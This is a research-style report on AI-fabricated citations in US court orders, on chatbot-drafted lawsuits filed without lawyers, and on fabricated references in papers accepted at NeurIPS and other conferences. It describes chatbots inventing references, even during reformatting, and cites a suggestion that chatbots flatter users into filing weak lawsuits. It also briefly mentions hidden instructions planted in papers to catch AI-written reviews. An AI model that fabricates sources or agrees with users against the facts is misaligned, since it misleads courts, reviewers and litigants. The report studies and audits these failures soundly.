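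The corrected order still cited a non-existent case, which Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, identifies as *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate's letter three months later did not mention it. The letter also does not make clear whether the replacement was the properly reviewed final draft or the early draft with the state's corrections added. If it was the final draft, the review had missed an error that a database lookup should catch. Otherwise, chambers had apparently still not checked the citations.

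On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, cancelled a later injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law and gave the case to a different judge. The court describes the power to reassign a case as extraordinary and rarely invoked. At the hearing, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeal judges had asked how they could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. The court called the proceedings "a botch job" in its opinion but imposed no sanction. It also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so the injunction might have been cancelled even without the AI errors.

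The state can now enforce the law while the case continues. The teachers, students and others who challenged it have therefore lost their protection, although they did not cause the errors and were consulted on the request to correct them.

### When litigants have to check the court

The courts discussed in the previous section want lawyers to check their opponents' citations. After these three orders, a careful lawyer will also check the judge's. The losing side has the strongest reason to do this, and it reported the errors in all three cases. The winning side has less reason, because an error could undo its win. A false citation is therefore most likely to go uncorrected when the loser cannot afford to look it up, or when the parties settle soon after the order.

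Pointing out a judge's error is also more awkward than pointing out an opponent's, because the same judge will usually decide the rest of the case. The CorMedix lawyers made clear that they were not asking Neals to reconsider his ruling. The cost is harder to recover, too. Shahid's $2,500 came from the opposing lawyer, and it would not have been available if the trial judge's own staff had invented the cases. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers, since ethics rules require them to be competent and diligent. Such sanctions may deter carelessness, but they would not reimburse the litigant.

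Litigants also need to see the order they are checking. Neals and Wingate removed their flawed orders from public view, partly so that people without lawyers would not rely on them. Removal protects future readers but makes it harder to establish what went wrong. The Fifth Circuit judges wrote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy of Wingate's original order to a later motion. Leaving each order on the docket with a prominent notice of withdrawal would have warned readers and preserved the evidence. Wingate wrote that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion as such.

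Removing an order does not affect copies lawyers have already saved or cited, as the second drug company's lawsuit shows. A false citation in a court order is also more persuasive than one in a brief, because a lawyer who looks up the order finds a real document with a judge's name on it. The lawyer discovers the problem only by also looking up the cases the order cites.

### New rules in chambers

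Neals had told his staff in person not to use generative AI for research or drafting. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened his review process. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but the intern had already broken the spoken one. The ban's scope is also unclear, because Neals accepts that ordinary legal research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule should expose a fabricated case like *Cousins*, because there would be nothing to print. It would expose misquotations like those in the CorMedix opinion only if the second clerk read the printed pages.

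Extra review does little if drafts can still reach the docket without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chambers run three checks in a row and that each has a pass-through rate of 20%. Only 0.8% of the errors in a reviewed draft would survive. But if one draft in 50 skips the checks, all of its errors survive, and the overall share becomes

*0.98 × 0.8% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.8%*

More than 70% of the surviving errors would then come from the few drafts that nobody reviewed. Adding a fourth check would reduce the total only to about 2.2%, while ensuring that every draft was reviewed would reduce it to 0.8%. Wingate's printouts may help here because a draft with no cases attached is visibly unfinished. The clerk's office could prevent skipped reviews more directly by refusing any order without a signed record of the cite-check.

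Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors saw more to gain from adopting the technology than from banning it. In a speech published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley focused more on who is responsible for AI output than on the tool itself. He argued that judges cannot excuse errors by blaming an intern or a clerk, just as lawyers cannot blame a paralegal.

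The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that a task force had issued interim guidance for the federal judiciary on 31 July 2025, after both flawed federal orders had appeared. The guidance allows judges and their staff to use AI, but recommends that they independently verify everything it produces and states that they are accountable for the result. It also cautions against delegating decisions to AI and advises users to consider whether to disclose its use, but these are only recommendations. When Grassley published the judges' replies, he called for permanent policies.

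Unless judges disclose their use of AI, litigants may not know which orders need closer checking. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, an appeal from a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI for parts of a Texas election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeal judges were not certain whether the case described to the newspaper was the one before them.

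## Lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts

The false citations in *Noland* and *Shahid* came from lawyers, but anyone may sue in a US federal court without a lawyer. The filing fee is $405, which courts can waive for people who cannot afford it. Self-represented litigants once had to write the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, alone or on a court's template, but a chatbot can now draft it in minutes. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that 804 of the 1,353 cases in one database of AI errors in court involved self-represented litigants. Most research on these lawsuits measures their volume rather than their errors.

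Federal judges must read self-represented filings generously. Under *Haines v. Kerner*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision, they look past technical defects and try to find a valid claim in what the litigant wrote. This protects people who have a good claim but don't know how to put it into legal form. It also shifts work from the litigant to the judge and law clerks, who do part of what a lawyer would have done. Gough and Taylor Poppe's *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* describes earlier research in which judges struggled to help such litigants while staying neutral, and court clerks were unsure how much they could legally tell litigants.

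### The rise since 2022

Gough and Taylor Poppe examined federal cases from 1999 to 2018 and found no dramatic rise in self-representation, although many judges and scholars believed there was one. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found a recent rise, using records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, and 46 million docket entries. The self-represented share stayed near 11% for almost two decades and was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. It then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490.

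These shares leave out the Northern District of Florida, where mass litigation over earplugs made by 3M brought in huge numbers of short complaints filed without a lawyer. U.S. Courts' *Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025), which covers every district, gives a share of 22.6% for fiscal 2024, and the U.S. Courts table for 2025 gives 16.7%. The official totals therefore show self-representation falling steeply in a year when it rose in most of the country.

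Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in civil rights, foreclosure and other types of case where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a model of why cheaper drafting would have this effect. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or give up. Suing alone is the best choice when the value of the claim, *v*, satisfies

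*d / s ≤ v ≤ (p − d) / (l − s)*

*d* is the cost of drafting, *p* is the lawyer's price, and *s* and *l* are the chances of winning alone and with a lawyer. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person suing alone wins 20% of the time and puts $3,000 worth of effort into drafting. People will then sue alone over claims worth between $15,000 and $17,500. If a chatbot halves the drafting cost, that range widens to between $7,500 and $21,250.

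The people added at the bottom of the range would otherwise have given up, so their cases are new. Those added at the top would have hired a lawyer, so they do not increase the number of cases, but their filings lose the check a lawyer might have made. The evidence suggests most of the growth is new cases. Shah and Levy found no fall in filings by lawyers, and Zhang and colleagues found that household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its 2010s trend.

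### Docket entries and court time

Shah and Levy counted the docket entries in the first 180 days of cases in 54 of the 94 federal district courts, the ones with complete data. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court than before generative AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases had risen by about 87%:

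*1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58*

More of the extra activity therefore comes from additional lawsuits than from busier ones.

Each docket entry takes somebody's time. When a litigant files a motion, the clerk's office processes it, the opponent usually answers it and the judge rules on it. But the count treats a 40-page motion the same as a one-line notice of a hearing, so if a chatbot triples the length of a motion, the reading triples and the count stays the same. Entries can also increase for good reasons, such as a litigant answering a motion instead of missing the deadline. Hours worked by judges and staff would be a better measure, but the study has no data on them.

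The share of cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as in 2015–2019. It should have risen if judges had quickly dismissed the new cases as worthless, and fallen if the courts had become overloaded, but both could be happening at once and cancelling out. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending* shows that the number of pending civil cases fell by 19% in fiscal 2025, but this national total can't resolve the question because it includes mass litigation, where one settlement can close thousands of cases.

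Starting in 2023, immigrants who had waited months or years for decisions on their applications shared instructions online for suing the federal immigration agency in Vermont's federal court, because it was small and fast. Shah and Levy reproduce one guide whose writer drafted the lawsuit with Microsoft Copilot, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it before filing. Self-represented cases in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, most of the court's civil caseload. But the following year the court closed more cases than it received, and its pending cases fell from 494 to 419. These lawsuits ask only for a decision on a delayed application, so many probably end once the agency decides, whereas a civil rights lawsuit could take far more work.

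### AI text and dismissals

To test whether litigants were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 200 random complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers, so it does not show what share of self-represented litigants use AI.

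Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented. Its main objection is that AI-text detectors are unreliable. They tend to flag the writing of non-native English speakers, they miss paraphrased AI text, and the study that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not test it on legal documents. The test on the 800 older complaints addresses much of this objection, because they are legal documents from before the technology spread and Pangram wrongly flagged only one. However, they may include few complaints by non-native speakers suing alone, and the false positive rate for that group could be higher. The test also does not measure how much AI text Pangram misses, but any misses would make the 18% figure too low.

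Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, reached a similar result without a commercial detector. The study scored 12,842 complaints filed without a lawyer on three features of chatbot prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. It covered civil rights cases and a broad category of claims under other federal statutes, where self-representation had risen most. Some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release also scored high. After subtracting that share, Cohen-Sasson found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of later complaints that did not use a court template.

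| Complaints since ChatGPT, without a template | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The dismissal figures cover only finished cases, so the gap may change as slower ones end. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints did not win more often either, although too few cases reached a judgment to detect a small difference. For the same length of text, flagged complaints contained over a third more citations for the court to check. The extra citations probably helped the plaintiffs little, because a federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot has only the facts the user supplies.

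Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end, but the two studies are compatible. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

People whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may be more likely to use a chatbot, so the gap does not prove that AI made the complaints worse. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots encourage weak lawsuits by agreeing with their users. In the example above, a person led by a chatbot to expect a 40% chance of winning would sue over a claim worth $3,750. At the true chance of 20%, that lawsuit would bring in $750 on average and cost $1,500 to draft.

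### Economic hardship and federal enforcement

Shah and Levy say they have not estimated a causal effect. Chatbots became available to everyone at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. They argue only that the timing is hard to explain without AI. According to Georgetown Law, economic hardship and politics could explain the timing just as well.

On hardship, the reply notes that household debt and missed payments have grown since 2021, and that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. It adds that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which would make 17% look less unusual. But Zhang and colleagues report that the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022.

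Both statements concern non-prisoner civil cases but seem to use different counts. The courts' annual tables count filings, while the case records of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, also include transferred and reopened cases and give higher shares. The reply's 14% fits the case records, and its 17% comes from the annual tables.

| Fiscal year | Filing tables | Case records |
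|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.5% | 10% (Georgetown Law) |
| 2012 | 12.0% | 14% (Georgetown Law) |
| 2022 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The other case-record figures and the filing shares from 2022 on come from Shah and Levy. The earlier filing shares come from the U.S. Courts tables for 2008 and 2012. Both columns show a larger rise in the three years after 2022 than in the four years after 2008. The earlier rise had also faded by 2014, when the share was 10.3%, according to the U.S. Courts table for that year. Hard times seem to push more people into court without a lawyer, but judging by the earlier rise, they would explain only part of the recent increase.

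The hardship explanation does not fit other data well either. If more people were being sued over debts, there should be more self-represented defendants, but cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from an average of 4,650 a year in 2015–2022 to 3,896 in 2025. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver dropped from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared. Combined with the study's filing counts, this implies that people with waivers account for only about a quarter of the growth. However, some people who can pay the $405 filing fee may still be unable to afford a lawyer.

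The political explanation, that federal agencies cut back enforcement, is harder to dismiss. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits and lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on these agencies had to sue on their own. The largest annual jump in self-representation came in fiscal 2025.

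Measures differ on how much of the rise came before this retreat. The filing share had gained 2.9 of its 5.2 points by September 2024, months before the new administration took office. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, which removes any local change that affected both. On that comparison, the rise in self-representation was only 1.5 points by fiscal 2024 but 6.6 points in 2025, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends. Most of this increase therefore coincided with the retreat. The comparison cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of the retreat, since prisoners presumably have less access to chatbots and less need for the consumer and workplace protection that the agencies provided.

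Lawyers' filings are better evidence, because if weaker enforcement leaves more wrongs unaddressed, lawyers should be filing more lawsuits too. The figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper imply that civil rights cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled between the 2010–2022 average and fiscal 2025, while other civil rights cases grew by about 13%. Weaker enforcement may explain why more people sued, but it does less to explain why so many of them sued without a lawyer. If easier drafting were driving the growth, one would expect little change in California's small-claims filings, which need only a one-page form, and they did not rise at all.

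Government policy clearly caused some of the increase. Immigration cases with a self-represented plaintiff went from roughly 900 a year to 3,100, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the recent ones mainly to people challenging their detention during the 2025 enforcement surge. AI probably accounts for a good part of the remaining growth, but none of these studies can measure how much.

### The objection to "burden"

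Georgetown Law also objects to calling self-represented litigants a burden, because it sees this as blaming people for using the only help they can afford. It points out that filings by lawyers have grown too, and that companies use AI to file debt-collection lawsuits in bulk in state courts.

The share of growth in federal civil filings that comes from self-represented litigants depends on the baseline. Shah and Levy calculate that it is 59% when measured against the 2005–2022 average. Zhang and colleagues' counts give about 35% when measured from 2022 alone, a year when lawyers filed unusually few cases. Measured from 2019, self-represented litigants account for all of the growth, because filings by lawyers fell slightly. Cases with lawyers on both sides also now have 23% more docket entries each in their first 180 days, so a court that tried to reduce the additional work only among people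 without lawyers would miss a large part of it.

### How courts have responded

A staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota saw a "50 percent uptick" in non-prisoner filings from about March 2025, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted by Georgetown Law. This is consistent with Shah and Levy's district figures, in which Minnesota's self-represented filings in fiscal 2025 were 46% above their highest annual level before 2023.

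Courts were trying to reduce this work long before chatbots. Many districts run self-help centres, and the federal judiciary publishes template complaints. The Federal Judicial Center's *Assistance to Pro Se Litigants in U.S. District Courts* (2011) surveyed court clerks and chief judges about which measures helped most. Certification rules like the Tenth Circuit's may now discourage some false citations, and screening software may catch others, but neither reduces the number of claims a judge has to decide.

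Congress sets the number of federal judges, and courts cannot simply refuse cases. Shah and Levy therefore suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges, or even creating a new lower court that handles the simplest ones mostly with AI. They also want judges to be free to use AI. The judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges to use it for drafting opinions, though Shah and Levy believe federal guidance prohibits this. Levy told 404 Media that AI could take over routine parts of the work while human judges still did the judging. This can save time, but it can also add errors, as happened in the CorMedix opinion.

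Cohen-Sasson recommends staff training and better procedures for sorting new cases, and advises against banning litigants from using AI. A ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt people with good claims.

### Access to justice and its price

Being able to file a complaint is a real gain for someone who could never have written one. Cohen-Sasson points out that people value being heard even when they lose, and the higher share of newcomers among AI-flagged complaints suggests that AI is not just helping habitual litigants file more. But the study finds much more evidence that AI helps people draft complaints than that it helps them get a remedy.

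In Shah and Levy's data, settlements in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. There were roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement, slightly better than the old ratio of three to one. Georgetown Law notes that these litigants now lose less often and settle more, but does not mention that dismissals rose from 60% to 63% of outcomes. Dismissals and losses together still fell from 79% to 76%. This is a modest improvement, and its value depends on what the settlements were worth, which the study does not report.

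Levy calls the net benefit "an open question" because wider access may make everyone wait longer. Waits have not grown so far, so the extra work has fallen mainly on judges, court staff and opposing parties. Shah and Levy expect federal agencies to be especially affected, because suing them has become cheaper but responding to a lawsuit has not. Courts could save time by dismissing more cases after a quick look, but someone still has to read each complaint, because polished writing is no longer a sign of a strong claim and a badly written complaint may still contain one.

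## Fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025

Unlike courts, which pay the people who read filings, AI research relies on volunteers to review papers. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most prestigious. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and fabricated references, reported 100 fabricated references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Later audits with other tools found more.

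### What reviewers judge

Authors submit papers to NeurIPS in the spring with their names removed. At least three researchers assess each paper, and many reviewers have papers of their own under review. In 2025 reviewers had five weeks to do this work. An area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, which more senior chairs confirm.

NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) ask reviewers to score a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. The scores cover whether the paper supports its claims and cites the relevant earlier work, so a reviewer should object if an important rival method is missing. But the guidelines do not tell reviewers or area chairs to check whether the cited works exist. They also advise caution about opening web links in a submission, because these links may be unsafe or record who visits.

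The NeurIPS board says it told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). A reviewer could follow that instruction by reporting a reference that looks odd without looking up the others, and most seem to do no more. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in reference entries unchecked. The survey had only 94 valid responses, so these shares are rough.

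Checking everything would take a long time. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, up from 9,467 in 2020, and 20,518 reviewers. With three reviews per paper,

*21,575 × 3 ÷ 20,518 ≈ 3.2 papers per reviewer*

Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, extracted 2,649 references from 50 NeurIPS papers, an average of about 53 per paper. At that rate, a typical reviewer would have about 167 references to check, which would take more than eight hours at an assumed three minutes each. Reviewers would spend about 170,000 hours in total, two-thirds of it repeating lookups by another reviewer of the same paper.

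### GPTZero's audit

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with GPTZero's Hallucination Check tool. The tool searches the web and academic databases for each reference's title, authors, venue and link, and flags any that it cannot find or can only partly match. A GPTZero employee then checked every flag by hand. The company published 100 confirmed cases, which it says came from 51 papers in one place and 53 in another. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, found that GPTZero's table covers 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned.

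Readers could spot a few of the fabricated references without looking them up. One lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have a preprint number ending in "XXXX". Anyone who read the reference lists should have noticed these, so the reviewers of those papers probably did not read the lists. Most of the other fabricated references look ordinary. One combines the title of a real paper on predicting clicks with the author names, year and conference of a different real paper.

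Ansari sorted the 100 references into types and judged 66 to be complete inventions. Another 27 mixed real and false details, and four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Only one person did the sorting, and it is not always clear whether a reference is badly garbled or invented.

Ansari also traced one invented reference to an earlier preprint and suggested that a language model had learned it from there and reproduced it. But the preprint is probably an earlier draft of the NeurIPS paper, since both are called "NFL-BA" and describe near-field light bundle adjustment, a technique for mapping a scene from camera images. The authors may therefore have kept the reference from their own draft.

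GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding many errors. Its chief executive told Goldman that ICLR, another large AI conference, had already hired the company to check submissions. Stringhini and Blackburn, two professors who have chaired conferences, tested GPTZero's findings independently by running a free tool they built, Hallucinator, on 50 of the papers. It flagged 172 references, and they confirmed by hand that 107 were fabricated, including 71 of the 100 on GPTZero's list. Of the other 29 on that list, the papers' authors had apparently already corrected 26, and Hallucinator misread the titles of three. GPTZero had missed or left out the remaining 36 confirmed fabrications, so its count was, if anything, too low.

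Even so, fabricated references were rare enough to discourage anyone from looking for them. GPTZero's figures amount to one fabricated reference per 48 papers. If that rate held for all submissions, a reviewer who checked every reference in three papers a year would find one about every 15 years.

### The board's reply

The NeurIPS board answered that even if 1.1% of papers had bad references because of AI, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". It suggested that an author might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. It also said working out the implications would take significantly more effort.

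The formatting explanation is plausible for some of the 100. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a blogger who signs as Jessica (2026) describes a friend who gave a chatbot a complete and correct reference list to reformat just before a deadline. The chatbot added a paper that does not exist and named the friend as one of its authors. Reformatting with a chatbot can therefore invent a whole reference as well as garble a real one, and a reader cannot tell from the reference alone how it got there.

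Jessica still rejects the board's conclusion. She thinks a conference should treat an invented reference as it would an invented experimental result, whether or not the author meant to invent it, because references support a paper's claims. AI researchers in particular can hardly claim not to know what chatbots do. Stringhini and Blackburn add that correcting the reference is not enough if AI also wrote the claim it was supposed to support. They have seen whole paragraphs about earlier research in which every reference was fabricated.

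The board is right that a false reference does not invalidate an unrelated proof. But a paper often seems new because of how it compares itself with earlier work, and a fabricated reference in that comparison could mislead a reviewer about the paper's originality. Someone would have to read the sentences that cite the 100 references to find out how much damage they did, and neither the board nor GPTZero has reported doing this.

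A bad reference also raises doubts about how carefully the authors checked everything else. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI. That estimate comes from an AI-text detector, so it is less reliable than the reference checks.

The judges in *Noland* could fine the lawyer and still decide the appeal on its merits. A conference cannot impose fines, and if it rejects a paper to punish carelessness, it may also lose a sound result.

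### A larger count from RefChecker

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited papers accepted at three AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Their free tool, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for any it cannot resolve. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong. They did not count errors in the year or venue, or minor variations in names.

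The share of references that failed was usually below 1%. Yet in 2025 roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely fabrications. The two figures fit together because reference lists are long. With 53 references per paper, two fabrications in every twentieth paper require a rate of only

*2 ÷ (20 × 53) ≈ 0.2%*

Some papers had five or more, and a few affected papers had won awards.

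One in twenty would be about 265 NeurIPS papers, five times as many as GPTZero listed, even though that figure excludes papers with a single fabrication. Part of the gap may come from errors that GPTZero missed, but RefChecker may also count too many. In the sample output on PyPI, which distributes the software, RefChecker rates a reference as a likely fabrication because a web search found no trace of it. A real work that databases index poorly can get the same result, as *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) points out.

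USENIX Security provides a rough check on RefChecker's count. Its chairs rejected 21 of 1,181 papers (1.8%) in the first round of submissions for 2026 for citing non-existent work, according to Stringhini and Blackburn. RefChecker flagged two or more such references in one in twenty of the papers accepted a year earlier. Either the chairs missed many affected papers in 2026, authors had become much more careful, or a person checking the flagged papers would have cleared many of them. For NeurIPS, the true share of affected papers probably lies between GPTZero's 1% and RefChecker's 5%.

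Some of these errors have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues and confirmed 739 invalid references by hand. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so people must have made many of the earlier errors. Similar mistakes could account for about half of the 2025 figure.

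### Whether review removes affected papers

An audit of accepted papers cannot show how many fabrications reviewers caught, because the papers containing them never appeared. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from language-technology conferences. It examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, matching the titles of references against databases and checking the unmatched ones by hand. The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. These are minimums, because the search covered mainly references to preprints and to the conferences' own papers.

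The study also compared parts of each conference. The main programme is the most selective. Findings is a companion volume for sound papers not accepted to the main programme, and workshops are smaller events with their own, usually lighter, review. The table shows the share of affected papers in 2025, with the conferences in date order.

| Conference | Main programme | Findings | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
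| NAACL | 0.84% | 2.11% | 3.04% |
| ACL | 0.82% | 1.30% | 3.78% |
| EMNLP | 3.32% | 3.20% | 5.26% |

At NAACL and ACL, workshop papers were about four times as likely to be affected as main-programme papers. This suggests that stricter review filtered out some affected papers. However, careful authors may also write stronger papers, which would produce the same pattern even if no reviewer checked the references.

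The results from EMNLP, the latest of the three conferences, make peer review look like a weaker filter. The main programme and Findings had almost the same rate of fabricated references, although reviewers had rated the main papers more highly. The gap with the workshops had also narrowed.

More direct evidence comes from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose 2026 chairs wrote that reviewers had identified many non-existent references, which led to rejections. They did not say how many, so we cannot calculate what share got past review.

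GPTZero confirmed fabricated references in 50 of 300 papers under review for ICLR 2026 (17%), compared with 1.1% of accepted NeurIPS papers. The difference would suggest that review is a very effective filter, but GPTZero has not explained how it chose the 300 papers, and an earlier article of its own counted 50 references instead of 50 papers. Other chairs have found far lower rates among submissions. Stringhini and Blackburn found fabricated references in 8 of 408 submissions (2.0%) to ACSAC 2025, a security conference, and 11 of 298 (3.7%) to ICWSM 2026, a conference on social media research.

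### Rejections in 2026

ACL rejected more than 100 papers after accepting them for its 2026 conference because they cited non-existent literature. The chairs found these papers while checking the final versions. They used software to find suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed each one. The chairs rejected the papers whether a person or an AI model had invented the reference. ACL called this desk rejection, although reviewers had already read and approved every paper and some authors may have made travel plans.

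ACL later added that its executive had decided the affected papers "must go through the normal resubmission process", so authors cannot regain their place just by correcting the reference. Resubmission also makes more work for the volunteer reviewers. At three reviews per paper, 100 rejected papers had already used 300 reviews and will need 300 more if their authors all resubmit.

Checking references at submission would avoid most of this waste. The chairs explained that they could use the software on the final versions because those papers no longer had to be anonymous. Other conferences have checked earlier, and the software is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one of their scans at about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, scanning every submission to NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $900.

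Checking what the software flags is the larger burden. In the ACL study, the software flagged 16.5% of papers, and only one in ten of those contained a fabrication. At the same rate, NeurIPS would have about 3,600 papers to check. That would take 300 hours at an assumed five minutes each, compared with 170,000 hours if every reviewer looked up every reference. Harder cases can take much longer. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 flagged references, whereas Stringhini and Blackburn sorted their 172 in minutes.

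Sakai and colleagues found that 77% of papers with four or more flags were affected, compared with 5% of those with one. A chair who checked only the papers with four or more flags would save time but find just 59 of the 295 affected papers.

Several conferences adopted stricter policies for 2026. EMNLP announced that GPTZero would check every reference in every submission and that senior committee members would verify the flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection, and all the paper's authors may become ineligible to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. ICLR also rejects papers with fabricated references. It uses AI-text detectors to decide which papers its area chairs should examine, but acts only if a chair finds concrete evidence. (Reviewers face checks too. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes hiding instructions in papers to catch people who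 had AI write their reviews.)

A conference that screens every reference is likely to catch fabrications, whereas a court catches only the errors that somebody happens to look up. Authors who expect this screening have good reason to spend two or three hours checking their references first. They can also use the free tools themselves to find and remove fabrications before submission. None of this screening detects real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for, which Stringhini and Blackburn consider the more insidious problem.

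NeurIPS has so far changed less. NeurIPS (2026) states in its main-track handbook that authors are responsible for their references and that hallucinated citations violate its Code of Conduct. Penalties for violating its ethics rules can include revoking a paper's publication. But on its 2026 review form, NeurIPS still does not ask anyone to check references.

### Wrong accusations

None of these audits or conference statements reports an author who lost a paper over a reference that later proved real. But the tools flag many sound references, and only the human check afterwards protects authors. At ICLR, GPTZero's tool flagged 90 papers and its staff confirmed 50. Hallucinator flagged 172 references, of which 65 were false positives, mostly caused by misread PDFs and author lists that did not match the databases.

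A reference may also fail to match a database because the database is wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing-education papers whose authors did not seem to match the records of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher. In 229 cases the error was in the publisher's data. Another 188 were acceptable variants. The 225 references with real errors in the author list mostly left out one or more authors, a mistake people also make without AI. The study used a much stricter definition of hallucination and found 17 in the 2026 proceedings of the field's largest conference, affecting 2.3% of papers.

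Checking by hand does not settle every case either. One entry on GPTZero's list is a 2024 "preprint" attributed to four researchers who have published together. GPTZero found no paper with that title, but it would also have found nothing if the four had written the manuscript and not yet released it. A checker could also mistake a fabricated reference for a real one, because some fabricated references now appear in Google Scholar after AI-generated papers cited them.

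Sakai and colleagues warn against penalising authors automatically, since a false entry may come from Google Scholar or a reference manager that the author trusted. EMNLP's rule could bar co-authors who never touched the reference list. The Kansas judge was similarly strict in fining two lawyers who had put their names to a brief without reading it, but they could first explain themselves to the court.

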